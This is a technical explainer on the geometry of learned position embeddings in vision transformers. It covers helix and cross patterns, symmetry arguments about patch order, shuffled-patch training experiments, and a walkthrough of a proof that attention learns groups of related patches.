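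A helix combines a circle with a steady movement in a third direction. For a helix of radius 1 that rises by h at each step, the squared distance between positions Δ steps apart is

$$2-2\cos(\omega\Delta)+h^2\Delta^2$$

On a helix with 8 positions per turn and a rise of h = 0.1 per position, the squared distance is 4.16 between positions half a turn apart and 0.64 between positions a full turn apart. Without the rise, positions a full turn apart would coincide, as they do on a circle. Yedidia notes that the helix explains the periodic cosine similarities in GPT-2, which *What Do Position Embeddings Learn?* also plotted.

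Later work found a similar shape beyond the input table. Song and Zhong (2023), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, averaged GPT-2's internal vectors at each position over thousands of texts. The averages formed a spiral across layers and occupied about 11 or 12 dimensions. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* (2025) found clear positional patterns in every pair of the first six principal components. Three dimensions therefore capture the main shape but not all of the structure.

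Song and Zhong also proved that a sufficiently smooth similarity matrix is close to one built from a few low-frequency cosine waves. This explains why smooth similarities lead to curves like the GPT-2 spiral, but not why training makes the similarities smooth. They found that smoothness depends on the data, and that models trained on arithmetic can lack it.

Wrapping the numbered list of patches around a helix with 14 positions per turn could make vertical neighbours similar, because each patch would sit directly above the one below it in the image. But it would also put patches 13 and 14 side by side, as in raster order, even though they are at opposite edges of the image. Using one curve for the row vectors and another for the column vectors avoids this, and their sums form a two-dimensional surface.

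### A vector shared by all positions

All the position embeddings may also contain the same additional vector. It carries no information about position, but it makes every pair more similar. Take the sum form again, with squared length 2, and add a shared vector of squared length 2 at right angles to all the row and column vectors. The cosine becomes

$$\frac{2+a+b}{4}$$

Two patches far apart in both directions now have similarity 0.5 instead of 0. The similarity between distant patches in the same row rises from 0.5 to 0.75, which halves the contrast between the cross's arms and the background. If the shared vector has squared length 18, the two similarities are 0.9 and 0.95, and the cross would be almost invisible on a colour scale from −1 to 1.

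A shared vector can also hide negative similarities. If its squared length is 2, it raises a similarity of −1 to 0, so the low point of a wave looks like no relation at all.

Subtracting the average of all the patch position embeddings from each one before computing cosines removes the shared vector completely and leaves all differences between positions unchanged. The average excludes the class token. Karkada and colleagues and Song and Zhong both subtract a mean before analysing their vectors.

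Negative values in a centred map are not enough to identify a wave, however. The centred embeddings sum to zero, so some of their similarities must be negative even without a wave. For instance, if the 14 row vectors are all at right angles to one another, and so are the 14 column vectors, centring lowers the similarity between patches in different rows and columns from 0 to about −0.08. It lowers the similarity between distant patches in the same row from 0.5 to 0.46.

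### Different tables with the same map

Rotating all the position embeddings together changes their numbers but not their lengths or the angles between them. If P is the table and Q is a rotation matrix, then

$$(PQ)(PQ)^\top=PQQ^\top P^\top=PP^\top$$

Rotating or reflecting all the position vectors together doesn't change their dot products or the similarity plot. Conversely, any two embedding tables of the same size with identical dot products differ only by a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. Cosines contain slightly less information because they also discard the vectors' lengths.

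Suppose the first number of each embedding depends only on the row and the second only on the column. Rotating these two numbers by 45 degrees in every embedding makes both depend on row and column, but leaves every similarity map unchanged. A cross can therefore indicate that row and column occupy separate directions, but we can't use it to determine which of the 768 numbers encode row and which encode column.

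Rotating the position embedding table doesn't change the similarities between its vectors, but it generally changes the attention scores unless the query and key matrices are adjusted to match. Two models could therefore have identical similarity plots and still use position differently.

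## Training experiments on where the layout comes from

In a standard vision transformer, the grid layout in a trained position table comes from the images, since a short symmetry argument rules out the patch numbers as its source. Training experiments with shuffled patches, random noise and missing position embeddings help narrow down which properties of the images matter.

### Renumbering the patches

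Suppose someone trains two copies of a vision transformer on a 14 by 14 grid of patches. The raster copy numbers the patch in row r, column c as 14r + c, and the column copy numbers it as 14c + r. The patch in row 1, column 6 is number 20 in the raster copy and number 85 in the column copy. The patch below it is number 34 in the raster copy and number 86 in the column copy. Both copies train on the same images in the same order and start with the same weights. Each place in the image also starts with the same random position vector in both copies, so row 85 of the column copy's position table initially equals row 20 of the raster copy's.

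Let X hold the patch vectors in raster order, let E be the patch part of the raster copy's table, and let P be the permutation matrix that turns raster order into column order. The column copy's input is PX + PE = P(X + E), which is the raster copy's input with its rows rearranged. Attention is permutation-equivariant, so the class token produces the same answer in both copies. The error is therefore the same, and so is the gradient for each place in the image. If G is the raster copy's gradient and η is the learning rate, one training step changes the column copy's table to

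$$P E - \eta P G = P(E - \eta G)$$

This is the raster copy's updated table in column order. The same is true after every later step, so the two finished tables differ only in row order. The reasoning also holds with weight decay and with Adam, the usual optimiser, because both treat each number in the table separately.

Xu and colleagues prove a closely related result. If the shuffle comes after the position embeddings are added, the embedding layer ends training with exactly the same parameters as it would without a shuffle.

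Two real training runs wouldn't start with matching vectors. But the starting vectors are drawn independently from the same distribution, so a rearranged starting table is exactly as probable as the original. The numbering therefore doesn't affect which layouts training tends to produce.

The remaining possible source of the layout is the data, including how the images are prepared. Some pairs of positions must show related content more often than others, or matter to the label in related ways, and training must give those positions similar vectors. Many training recipes crop each photograph at random before cutting it into patches, which shifts the same content to nearby positions. This could strengthen locality, but none of the experiments below isolates its effect.

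Kutscher and colleagues tested the prediction about accuracy. They trained a Base model with the patches in six orders, including row by row, column by column and in a spiral. For every order, accuracy was about 37.5% on ImageNet and 46.5% on a set of satellite images. These scores are low for a Base model, but the symmetry argument doesn't depend on how well the training goes.

### Shuffled photographs

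In *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure*, Jelassi, Sander and Li examined the table of position embeddings itself. They used CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 photographs of 32 by 32 pixels in 100 classes. They cut each photograph into square blocks and rearranged the blocks using the same permutation for every image. The blocks were 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 pixels wide, and a 32-pixel block leaves the photograph intact.

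The vision transformer had 7 layers and 2-pixel patches, which give a 16 by 16 grid. No block was smaller than a patch, so the shuffle changed the order of the patches but not their content. Two convolutional networks, ResNet-18 and VGG-19, were trained for comparison. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image, so it combines neighbouring pixels by design.

The convolutional networks did badly with 2-pixel blocks and recovered as the blocks grew. The vision transformer's accuracy was the same for every block size.

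Jelassi, Sander and Li then took a transformer trained with 2-pixel blocks and mapped the dot products between one patch's position embedding and those of all the other patches. The high values were scattered over the grid, but they formed compact spots when the researchers undid the permutation. The model had learned similar vectors for patches that were neighbours in the original photographs, even though the permutation had separated them in the images it received.

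The renumbering argument predicts this result for any model that learns local spots from ordinary photographs. The experiment is still useful because an overlooked detail in real code could let the numbering influence the table. If the table had reflected the numbering, it would have shown horizontal dashes before the permutation was undone and disorder afterwards.

These maps show spots, not crosses. The rows and columns in the plot of ViT-L/32 must also come from the data, but the shuffling experiment doesn't show which property of photographs produces them. They may appear because most photographs are upright, with sky near the top and ground near the bottom, so patches at the same height have related content even when they are far apart. Training on photographs rotated by random angles would test this. If upright scenes cause the cross, it should fade while locality remains.

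### Independent random patches

The labels could also be the source of the layout, since recognising an object often means combining neighbouring patches. Jelassi, Sander and Li tested this with artificial images in which the label depends on groups of neighbouring patches but the patches themselves are unrelated. They filled every patch with independent random numbers from a standard normal distribution. The label was the sign of

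$$f^*(X) = \sum_{\ell} \phi\big((X_i)_{i \in S_\ell}\big)$$

where each $S_\ell$ is a group of patches and φ is the same function for every group. On a 4 by 4 grid, for example, the groups could be the four 2 by 2 blocks. Their φ was a small convolutional network that cubes weighted sums of its inputs. Cubing a sum such as a + b produces mixed terms like 3a²b, so the label depends on which patches belong together.

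A one-layer vision transformer learned the task with a small error on new examples, but the dot products between its position embeddings looked random. If the embeddings had matched the labelling rule, each patch's embedding would have been most similar to those of the other patches in its group.

A labelling rule that combines neighbouring patches is not always enough to produce the layout. Jelassi, Sander and Li attribute the failure to the data's lack of spatial structure, and they prove that a simplified model groups together patches that tend to carry the same informative feature.

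A model can use the groups without giving their members similar vectors, because the query and key matrices can connect positions with dissimilar vectors. The experiment doesn't show whether the model did this.

The result comes from one small model and one artificial rule, so labels could still contribute to the layout in models trained on photographs. A more informative experiment would keep the rule fixed and gradually increase the correlation between patches in the same group to measure how much correlation the layout requires.

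### Why a built-in grid adds so little

If training on photographs already produces the layout, building it in by hand should bring little benefit. Dosovitskiy and colleagues gave this explanation for their comparison of position methods. Their full results, as percentages in the ImageNet test with five labelled images per class, were:

| Position method | Added once, before the first layer | Separate vectors at every layer | Same vectors at every layer |
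|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.38 | – | – |
| One vector per patch | 64.21 | 63.96 | 64.29 |
| Row vector joined to column vector | 64.00 | 64.05 | 64.02 |
| Relative offsets | 64.03 | – | – |

All the models with position information are within 0.33 points of one another. The results don't include the variation between training runs, so differences this small aren't enough to rank the methods.

The relative method doesn't have a two-dimensional grid built in either. It learns a vector for each difference between two patch numbers and uses it to adjust the attention score. A 14 by 14 grid has 391 such differences but 729 combinations of row and column offset, so some combinations share a vector. For example, the last patch in one row and the first patch in the next are on opposite sides of the image, but their numbers differ by one, so they share a vector with horizontal neighbours. Only the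 row-and-column method has the true grid built in, so the comparison includes just one test of whether that helps.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues' other suggestion, that any method can easily learn a 14 by 14 grid, could also be true, but a later experiment is evidence against it as a general claim. Chowdhury, Rahman and Taki (2025), in *LOOPE*, made images that are black except for one red, one green and one blue patch on a 14 by 14 grid. The model has to answer geometric questions, such as whether the red patch is farther from the green one or the blue one, and whether the three form a clockwise triangle. With a DeiT-Base model, average accuracy was 59.4% without position embeddings and 87.8% with a learned table. Fixed sine and cosine vectors computed from the patch number reached 93.1%, while fixed vectors computed from row and column reached 77.1%.

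So position methods can differ by 16 points on a grid of this size when the task depends on geometry. The row-and-column vectors did worst of the three, so the results don't favour a built-in grid. However, the models started with weights trained on ImageNet and learned only the position part from scratch, so part of the difference may reflect how well each method suits those weights.

ImageNet classification is a much weaker test of position, even when a model is trained on all the labels rather than five labelled images per class. In *An Image is Worth More Than 16×16 Patches*, Nguyen, Assran and colleagues (2024) trained a Base model with 16-pixel patches on all of ImageNet's labels. Its accuracy was 82.8% with learned position embeddings, 82.7% with fixed sine and cosine vectors, and 81.2% with none.

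The explanation based on the learned layout is still plausible, but the original comparison lacks a control to test it. A model could be trained with random position vectors that stay fixed during training, which would identify the patches without making neighbours similar. If this model also scored about 64% in the five-image test, being able to tell patches apart would be enough to explain the tie. A clearly lower score would suggest that the learned similarities help.

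### One token per pixel

In their main experiments, Nguyen and colleagues tested a learned table in a harder setting, with every pixel treated as a separate patch. They shrank ImageNet photographs to 28 by 28 pixels, so the table had 784 positions, and started it from random values. The comparison models used patches of 2 by 2 pixels on the same images and so had 196 positions.

| Model size | 2-pixel patches | Single pixels |
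|---|---|---|
| Small | 72.9% | 74.1% |
| Base | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| Large | 75.6% | 76.9% |

The pixel models did better at every size. On CIFAR-100 at its full 32 by 32 resolution, a Small pixel model reached 86.4%, against 83.7% with 2-pixel patches. On 64 by 64 ImageNet images, accuracy kept rising as the patches shrank to single pixels, which meant learning 4,096 position embeddings.

Nguyen and colleagues' scores make it unlikely that a learned table is unable to handle a thousand positions, even though Tay and colleagues' pixel transformer did poorly on CIFAR-10, an easier set with 10 classes. The comparison doesn't isolate the cause of that poor result, because Nguyen and colleagues' models were larger, had colour images and used a different training recipe.

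The usual way to shrink a photograph blends neighbouring pixels, which could leak information about the grid into each pixel. Nguyen and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a method that copies single pixels from the original. The Base pixel model's accuracy fell only from 76.1% to 75.6%, while that of the model with 2-pixel patches fell from 75.7% to 70.5%. The pixel model evidently doesn't depend on the blending.

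The pixel model's attention also became local without any built-in preference for neighbours. In the early layers, its attention was more concentrated on small groups of nearby pixels than the patch model's was. This suggests that the model learned which positions are close, but its attention could partly follow colour instead, because neighbouring pixels tend to have similar colours.

Dosovitskiy and colleagues supposed that the choice of position method matters more on a large grid. Nguyen and colleagues didn't report a pixel model with fixed position vectors or with none, so their pixel experiments can't test this.

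But Nguyen and colleagues found a limit to the renumbering argument. Rearranging the pixels in the same way in every image would only renumber the inputs of a pixel model, but in a patch model it also changes what each patch contains. When they swapped 25,000 pairs of pixels, which moves nearly every pixel in a 224 by 224 image, the accuracy of a model with 16-pixel patches fell from 82.8% to 57.6%, a far larger loss than removing the position embeddings caused. A patch model can learn how its patches fit together, but it relies on its designers to keep the pixels within each patch sensibly arranged. They suggest that the shuffle also undermines weight sharing, because one matrix has to process every patch even though each now holds an unrelated collection of pixels.

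### Models without a stable position signal

A vision transformer without position embeddings can still develop spatial structure in its internal vectors. Mannes (2026), in *Positional Encodings Anchor Spatial Structure in Vision Transformers*, measured this structure with the spatial similarity-distance correlation (SSDC). For every pair of patches, one computes the cosine similarity $S_{ij}$ of their residual streams, averaged over a batch of images, and the distance $D_{ij}$, which is the number of rows plus the number of columns between them. The SSDC is then a rank correlation over all pairs:

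$$\text{SSDC} = \rho_{\text{Spearman}}\big(\{S_{ij}\}_{i<j},\ \{-D_{ij}\}_{i<j}\big)$$

A 14 by 14 grid has 19,110 pairs. The SSDC is near 1 if closer pairs almost always have more similar vectors, and near 0 if similarity is unrelated to distance.

Mannes trained small 12-layer models on ImageNet-100, a subset of ImageNet, and averaged the results over four runs. Even before training, a model without position embeddings had an SSDC of 0.57 to 0.64, because neighbouring patches of a photograph look alike and a random network preserves much of that likeness. A high SSDC alone is therefore not evidence of learning. After training, the SSDC of the same kind of model started lower and rose steeply in the early layers, much like that of a model with a learned position table.

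To separate position from content, Mannes shuffled the patches of the test images but left the position embeddings in place. Without position embeddings, the SSDC fell to nearly zero in every layer, as it had to, because each vector in such a model moves with its patch. Models with learned embeddings, fixed sine and cosine vectors or rotary position embeddings all kept a substantial SSDC. Their internal vectors were organised partly by position, independently of what the patches contained.

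Another of Mannes's models had a learned position table but received its patches in a new random order at every training step. This model's SSDC was also close to zero when Mannes shuffled the test images. Jelassi, Sander and Li had used one fixed shuffle, which leaves each table row tied to one place in the original photograph. With a new shuffle at every step, each position instead receives content from all over the image, so nothing in training pushes any pair of position embeddings to be more similar than any other. Mannes measured internal vectors rather than the table, but this symmetry argument applies to the table as well.

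Models whose position information stayed tied to fixed places in the image also lost less accuracy when images were damaged. Mannes compressed the test images so heavily that the fine detail broke up into blocks, then measured what share of its accuracy each model lost. The loss was about 43% with learned or fixed embeddings and 30% with rotary embeddings. It was about 66% both without position embeddings and with the constantly reshuffled table, so a table helped only if its rows corresponded to fixed places.

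Mannes also shrank the learned embeddings of a trained model. At full strength, the SSDC on shuffled images rose by 0.47 between the input and the first layer. At 40% strength it didn't rise, and the loss of accuracy under compression grew from 43% to 63%. This fits the idea that spatial organisation protects the model, but shrinking the embeddings also weakens the position signal and gives the network inputs unlike those it was trained on. Mannes acknowledges that the experiment doesn't fully separate these effects, and that larger models may behave differently.

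### When the numbering does matter

The renumbering argument holds only if training can adjust the position vectors and attention treats all pairs of patches alike. A model that fails either condition can be sensitive to patch order.

Fixed sine and cosine vectors computed from the patch number are one such case. Renumbering gives each patch a different vector, and training can't change the vectors to compensate. Chowdhury and colleagues compared raster order with a Gilbert curve, a path that visits every cell of a rectangular grid and keeps consecutive patches next to each other. The curve avoids raster order's jump from the end of one row to the start of the next, but some neighbouring patches are still far apart along it.

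Which order gave higher accuracy varied with the dataset and the wavelengths. With a DeiT-Small model on CIFAR-100, accuracy rose from 71.9% in raster order to 77.7% along the Gilbert curve. On a set of pet photographs, it fell from 83.7% to 80.6%. On ImageNet, both orders gave 82.8%. A Base model on the pet photographs did better with the Gilbert curve for one set of wavelengths (76.5% against 73.6%) and with raster order for another (89.8% against 87.3%).

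The LOOPE method starts from the Gilbert curve and shifts each patch's number by up to 1 in either direction. A small convolutional network computes the shifts from the image and the patch coordinates. On CIFAR-100, this raised DeiT-Small's accuracy to 82.0%, about the same as the 81.6% with an ordinary learned table. The network also adds information about the image and the grid to the position vectors, so the gain doesn't come only from a better patch order.

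Chowdhury and colleagues also scored how steadily similarity falls with distance, on a scale where 2 is a perfectly steady decline. The learned table scored 1.75, against 1.96 for raster-order waves and 1.97 for LOOPE, and its similarity maps looked the least regular. But even a clear row-and-column pattern can lower the score, because similarity then depends on direction as well as distance. Their table was also learned alongside a pretrained network, which may have made it less orderly than the table of a model trained from scratch.

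Attention that depends on patch numbers also breaks the symmetry. Longformer, a transformer for long inputs, saves computation by letting most patches attend only to those with nearby numbers. If the window extends five numbers in each direction, patch 20 in raster order can attend to patches 15 to 25, but not to patch 34 directly below it. With column order, vertical neighbours could attend to each other directly, but horizontal ones couldn't. A learned position table can't undo this, because the window blocks the connection whatever the vectors are.

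Kutscher and colleagues tested Longformer, Transformer-XL and Mamba, which all depend on the order of the patches. Transformer-XL processes the list of patches in segments and carries a memory between them, while Mamba processes it step by step and updates a running state. All three models had learned position tables. On ImageNet, Transformer-XL gained 1.92 points when it processed the patches column by column instead of row by row, and lost 6.43 points with a spiral order. Longformer gained up to 1.83 points from other orders. Mamba did worse with any order other than rows or columns, probably because the version they used scans the image in four fixed directions along the rows and columns.

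Constantly changing the order was far more damaging than using an unsuitable fixed one. When Kutscher and colleagues drew a new random order for every batch, Transformer-XL reached 39.07% on ImageNet, 15.25 points below its result with the spiral order.

A grid of 196 patches has more than 10³⁶⁵ possible orders, too many to try them all. Kutscher and colleagues' method, REOrder, learns a score $z_i$ for each patch position. It builds an order one patch at a time, choosing each from those remaining with probability proportional to $e^{z_i}$. If three patches have the values 3, 2 and 1 for $e^{z_i}$, the chance of listing them in that order is 3/6 × 2/3, or one third. During training, REOrder raises the probability of orders that reduce the classification error, then fixes the order by sorting the patches from highest score to lowest.

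REOrder improved Mamba by up to 3.01 points on ImageNet and 13.35 points on the satellite images, but didn't improve Longformer on either. The 13.35-point gain came from a model that started with a diagonal order, which conflicts with Mamba's scan directions. Much of that gain may therefore be recovery from a poor starting order.

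## A proof that training can group related patches

The training experiments trace the grid layout to related content in the images, but they don't show how training turns related content into similar position embeddings. *Vision Transformers provably learn spatial structure* explains this mathematically for a simplified case. Jelassi, Sander and Li designed artificial images in which certain patches belong together, and proved that a small transformer learns which patches these are even though it is trained only to label the images correctly.

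### Images with hidden groups

Each artificial image has N patches, divided into L separate groups of C. The groups are the same in every image, but the transformer receives no information about them. Each image has a label y of +1 or −1. Some patches contain a feature, a fixed vector **w** of length 1 that stands for a useful detail such as a dog's nose.

In each image, one randomly chosen group is the signal group. Every patch in that group contains y**w**, so the sign of the feature matches the label. Each patch in the other groups contains +**w** with probability q/2, −**w** with probability q/2, and otherwise no feature. All patches also contain random noise at right angles to **w**.

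For example, suppose a 4 by 4 grid has four groups of 4 patches, and an image has the label +1. The signal group contains four +1s. If the other 12 patches contain five −1s and seven blanks, the total over the whole image is −1, which suggests the wrong label. Adding up each group separately avoids this mistake. If the five −1s are split two, two and one among the other groups, only the signal group has four matching signs.

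Jelassi, Sander and Li proved that a model which only applies a function to a weighted sum of all patches gets at least one image in eight wrong. A successful model therefore has to use the groups in some way.

The theory works equally well whether the patches in a group are neighbours or scattered, which fits the experiment with shuffled CIFAR-100 photographs. The important difference from the experiment with independent random patches is that patches in the same group tend to have related content.

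### Patch association

Jelassi, Sander and Li say a model has learned "patch association" when its position embeddings match the hidden groups. For every position, the C highest dot products between its embedding and all N embeddings, including its own, must come from members of its group. In the example, each position's top four must be itself and the other three members of its group.

This definition concerns only the ranking, so a group whose members are barely more similar to one another than to other patches satisfies it as well as a group of identical embeddings does.

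### A model with attention from position alone

In an ordinary transformer, attention scores depend on both content and position. The proof uses positional attention, in which the scores depend only on the position embeddings, so the attention weights are the same for every image. The query and key matrices are also fixed to the identity, which makes the score between positions i and j the dot product of their embeddings:

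$$A_{ij} = \mathbf{p}_i\cdot\mathbf{p}_j$$

Ignoring a scaling factor, softmax turns these scores into weights, and the model's output is

$$F(X)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sigma\Big(N\sum_{j=1}^{N}S_{ij}\,\mathbf{v}\cdot\mathbf{X}_j\Big),\qquad S_{ij}=\frac{e^{A_{ij}}}{\sum_r e^{A_{ir}}}$$

The value vector **v** measures how much of the feature each patch contains. Each position takes a weighted average of these measurements. The function σ raises that average to an odd power, such as 3, and adds a very small multiple of the average. Cubing keeps the sign but makes large values count far more than small ones. The sign of F is the predicted label.

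A 14 by 14 grid has 38,416 scores, but symmetry reduces them to three numbers. Swapping two whole groups, or two patches within a group, doesn't change how likely any image is. If all scores of the same kind also start equal, training must change them equally. The three numbers are:

- β, the score of a position with itself, which stays fixed
- γ, the score between two positions in the same group
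- ρ, the score between positions in different groups

A similar argument shows that **v** remains a multiple of **w**, so the only other number to track is its size, α.

The share of attention that a position gives to its own group, including itself, is

$$\frac{e^{\beta}+(C-1)e^{\gamma}}{e^{\beta}+(C-1)e^{\gamma}+(N-C)e^{\rho}}$$

With 16 positions in groups of 4, β = 1, ρ = 0 and γ = 0, the share is (2.72 + 3)/(2.72 + 3 + 12), or about 32%. If γ rises to 3, each of the other three group members contributes e³, or about 20.1, and the share becomes 62.97/74.97, or 84%.

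This is enough to correct the prediction for the example image with four +1s and five −1s. With **v** = **w** and the cube as σ, the output is about −78 when γ is 0 and about +4,600 when γ is 3. At the higher value, the positions in the signal group have large positive averages, which outweigh all the others when cubed.

### Why the same-group score grows faster

Let x_j be the measurement **v**·**X**_j for patch j, and let m_i be the weighted average that position i computes. Differentiating the output shows how a training step changes the score between them:

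$$\text{change in }A_{ij}\ \propto\ y\,\sigma'(N m_i)\,S_{ij}\,(x_j-m_i)$$

Training averages this over images, giving more weight to images the model gets wrong. The last factor raises the score if patch j supports the correct label more than position i's current average does. The factor σ′ is the slope of σ, which for a cube grows with the square of its input, so positions with a strong average have the largest effect.

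If i and j are both in the signal group, both factors help. Patch j has the correct sign, and position i has a strong average because it contains the feature and attends more to itself. If only i is in the signal group, the slope is large, but patch j is usually blank, so the score tends to fall slightly. If only j is in the signal group, patch j is useful, but position i is usually blank and has a small slope. The score between positions in different groups therefore changes much less than the score between positions in the same group.

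The argument relies on each position attending more to itself than to others at the start. If β were 0 as well, all positions would compute the same average, and the change in a score would depend only on patch j. Since the changes for all j add up to 0 and no position is special, each change would be 0 on average. The scores would stay at their starting values, so the model couldn't learn the groups.

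### Three phases of training

Jelassi, Sander and Li divide training into three phases. In the first, the value vector grows while the attention scores hardly change. The model learns what the feature looks like, but still adds it up over nearly the whole image, so random features often outweigh the signal group.

A larger value vector alone can't fix this, and the continuing errors now change the attention scores. The same-group score rises while the other-group score stays close to its starting value. Each rise makes the next one larger, because a higher γ increases both the weight S_ij and the averages in the signal group.

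Once the signal group contributes more than the random features, the value vector grows again until the model makes almost no errors.

Both scores start at 0 and γ grows faster from the first step, so the position's own group ranks highest almost immediately. This ranking defines patch association. The second phase widens the gap between the scores until it affects the predictions.

Attention doesn't have to shift as far as it does in the worked example. In the proof, the share of attention on a position's own group stays tiny when N is large, roughly N^0.01/N up to slower-growing factors. That share is still enough because the model multiplies each average by N and then raises the result to a power. But the proof describes what happens as N becomes very large, so it can't be used to predict how strong the grouping should be on a 14 by 14 grid, where N is 196 and N^0.01 is only about 1.05.

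### What the theorems establish

The main theorem covers an idealised case with unlimited training images, equal starting scores and a value vector that already points along **w**. In this case, gradient descent, the standard method of training in small steps, learns both patch association and the correct labels. A further theorem extends this result to small random starting values and a finite number of images, if the number of images grows as a suitable power of the vector length. The proof shows that the scores in this more realistic case stay very close to those in the idealised one.

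A model could also classify the images without patch association. Jelassi, Sander and Li proved that a one-layer transformer can make almost no errors even when no position's highest scores belong to its own group. For example, each position in group 1 could attend to group 2, each in group 2 to group 3, and so on, with the last group attending to group 1. The model would still add up every group separately, so its predictions would be just as good.

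Grouping therefore depends on how training proceeds and where it starts, as well as on the task. In the simplified model, a large part of the reason is that the fixed self score favours a position's own group over an arrangement such as the cycle.

The learned groups also help with new tasks. Suppose a new set of images has the same groups but a different feature, such as wheels instead of noses. If the attention scores stay fixed and only the value vector is trained, the number of images needed grows no faster than a power of log N. For an algorithm without the learned groups, it grows as a power of N. With few images, most groups never appear as the signal group, but the pretrained model can learn the feature from one group and recognise it in all the others.

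This could help explain why vision transformers adapt well to new image collections, but the theorem requires both tasks to have exactly the same groups of patches. It also doesn't separate the benefit of the position embeddings from the benefit of the visual features a real model learns in pretraining.

### Position-only attention on photographs

In the model, attention does not depend on image content. This may seem its least realistic assumption, so Jelassi, Sander and Li tested it on ImageNet. A "Tiny" vision transformer with 16-pixel patches reached 68.9% accuracy with this positional attention and 71.9% with ordinary attention. The two kinds of attention also gave similar results on three sets of smaller images, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and the house numbers of SVHN.

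A fixed pattern of attention is therefore enough to get most of the accuracy on these tasks. Nguyen and colleagues' Base model also did fairly well without position embeddings, losing only 1.6 points on ImageNet. Content and position can evidently replace each other to a large extent in image classification, although the two experiments used models of different sizes.

The ImageNet test supports only one of the proof's simplifications. The Tiny model has many layers, and its accuracy does not show whether its position embeddings form groups.

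### Where the proof differs from a real position table

The proof trains the scores A directly, not the embeddings that would produce them, so it allows scores that no position table could have. In the worked example, the self score β is fixed at 1, which means that each embedding has length 1. The dot product of two such embeddings can't be 3. A real table could raise γ to at most 1, which would give a patch's own group about 48% of the attention. A higher γ would require longer embeddings. Four identical embeddings of squared length 3 would give their group 87%.

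The same problem affects the theorem itself when N is large enough, because γ eventually exceeds β. But the early part of the argument probably carries over to a real table. If G is the gradient for the scores and η is the learning rate, one small step on the embeddings changes their dot products by approximately

$$-\eta\big[(G+G^\top)A+A(G+G^\top)\big]$$

At the start, random embeddings have similar lengths and are nearly at right angles to each other, so A is close to β times the identity matrix. If G is symmetric, the change is about −4ηβG, which has the same direction as a step taken directly on the scores. Training the embeddings should therefore also begin by making members of the same group more similar.

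Fixing the query and key matrices to the identity is a more serious simplification. It guarantees that each position initially attends most to itself, and the proof depends on this. In a real transformer, these matrices also start with random values, so a position's score with itself isn't systematically higher than its scores with other positions. The residual stream in a real transformer also keeps a patch's own content prominent, but the proof covers a single attention layer without a residual stream, so it can't establish whether this has the same effect.

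The disjoint groups limit which patterns the theory can explain. If the groups on a 4 by 4 grid are the four 2 by 2 blocks, every similarity map shows one uniformly bright block. Two adjacent patches on opposite sides of a block boundary are then no more similar than patches in opposite corners. In real position embedding tables, similarity usually falls gradually with distance, and each patch has a slightly different set of nearest neighbours.

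Jelassi, Sander and Li based their idea of local groups partly on a plot of a "Small" vision transformer with 32-pixel patches, trained on ImageNet. They rescaled its dot products to the range −1 to 1 and applied a threshold of 0.55. Such a threshold can hide gradual changes and the weaker arms of a cross, which have a similarity of only about 0.5 in the sum form.

The theory cannot account for a cross, which requires every patch to belong to a row group and a column group at once. Treating each row as a group produces only a horizontal bar, and treating each column as a group produces only a vertical one. The theory cannot account for waves either, because all patches outside a position's group have the same score.

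### Later proofs about attention

Later work removes some of these restrictions, but mostly by moving the learned structure out of the position embeddings. *Transformers Provably Learn Sparse Token Selection While Fully-Connected Nets Cannot* (2024) studies a task in which the model averages a few specified items from a list. In its proof, the full attention and value matrices are trained together, but each position has a fixed code with a single 1 and zeros elsewhere.

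Zhang, Meng and Cao (2025), in *Transformer Learns Optimal Variable Selection in Group-Sparse Classification*, also train all of a one-layer model's parameters together, starting from zero. In their task, the label depends on the contents of one fixed position, and they prove that nearly all the attention moves to that position, a much stronger shift than in the proof about patch groups. But their position vectors are fixed sine waves at right angles to one another, so training can't make any two more similar.

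In *Transformers Trained via Gradient Descent Can Provably Learn a Class of Teacher Models* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), a transformer learns to imitate another model, the teacher, in which each position averages a fixed set of K positions. These sets can be separate blocks, as in the earlier theory, or they can overlap. In one experiment, 20 positions formed a ring and each averaged itself and its two neighbours. The trained attention weights were close to one third for these three positions and near 0 for the rest.

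They also tried handwritten digits from the MNIST collection, cut into 81 patches. The teacher was the first layer of a small convolutional network, which averaged patches in groups of 9. The transformer recovered most of the groups, but failed for the first and last nine patches, at the top and bottom of the image. These patches are almost always blank, so they contain little information to learn from. A position table trained on such images might have a similar gap at the edges.

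The proof by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues uses independent random patches, the kind of data for which Jelassi, Sander and Li found no grouping in the position embeddings. These results are compatible for two reasons. The teacher provides a correct output for every position, which is far more information than one label per image. The transformer also stores the neighbourhoods in its combined query and key matrix, while its position vectors stay fixed at right angles to one another. Its attention can therefore be perfectly local even though a similarity plot of its position vectors would show no pattern.

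A real vision transformer can store spatial relations in the position table or in the matrices. The similarity plots show that at least some of them end up in the table, but none of these proofs explains how training divides them between the two.

### Possible explanations for crosses and waves

Karkada and colleagues have the most promising theory of wave patterns in embeddings. They traced the wave-shaped components of word embeddings to symmetry in how often words occur together. They also found slowly varying spatial patterns in embeddings related to geography, a case closer to a two-dimensional grid of patches. *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (2026) extends the theory to other symmetries, such as rotations of a sphere, and uses it to explain how language models represent the positions of objects in the night sky.

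Training that simply favours keeping similar items close together may be enough to produce waves in their embeddings. *Inducing Fourier Geometry* (2026) describes star embeddings trained with a penalty that pulls together stars of similar temperature and surface gravity. The embeddings developed wave-shaped components, although the penalty doesn't specify waves. In an idealised version of the problem, the best solutions are the smoothest patterns that still vary by a given amount, much like the slowest vibrations of a string.

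This theory would allow both waves and crosses when applied to patches. If the relation between two patches depended only on their row and column offsets, the similarity of their embeddings could also depend on those offsets, and it could take the sum form that produces a cross.

But the theory was developed for embeddings learned from how often words occur together, not for position tables trained through attention and image labels. Photographs also have edges, and their tops and bottoms usually differ, so the relation between two patches depends on where they are in the photograph as well as on the offset between them. A useful test would measure how strongly patch contents are related at each offset in the training photographs, then check whether the trained position table has the same pattern.

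## Whether trained models use the grid

Training can give neighbouring patches similar position embeddings, but the trained model does not necessarily use this similarity. Attention compares position embeddings only through the query and key matrices. If these matrices mapped every difference between position embeddings to zero, attention would treat all positions alike, even if a similarity plot showed a perfect cross.

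The purely positional part of an attention score also contributes less than the parts that involve image content. *Bi-Orthogonal Factor Decomposition for Vision Transformers* measures these parts in a supervised ViT-B/16 and in DINOv2, a model trained on unlabelled images. In both, content-content interactions contribute most, followed by content-position interactions.

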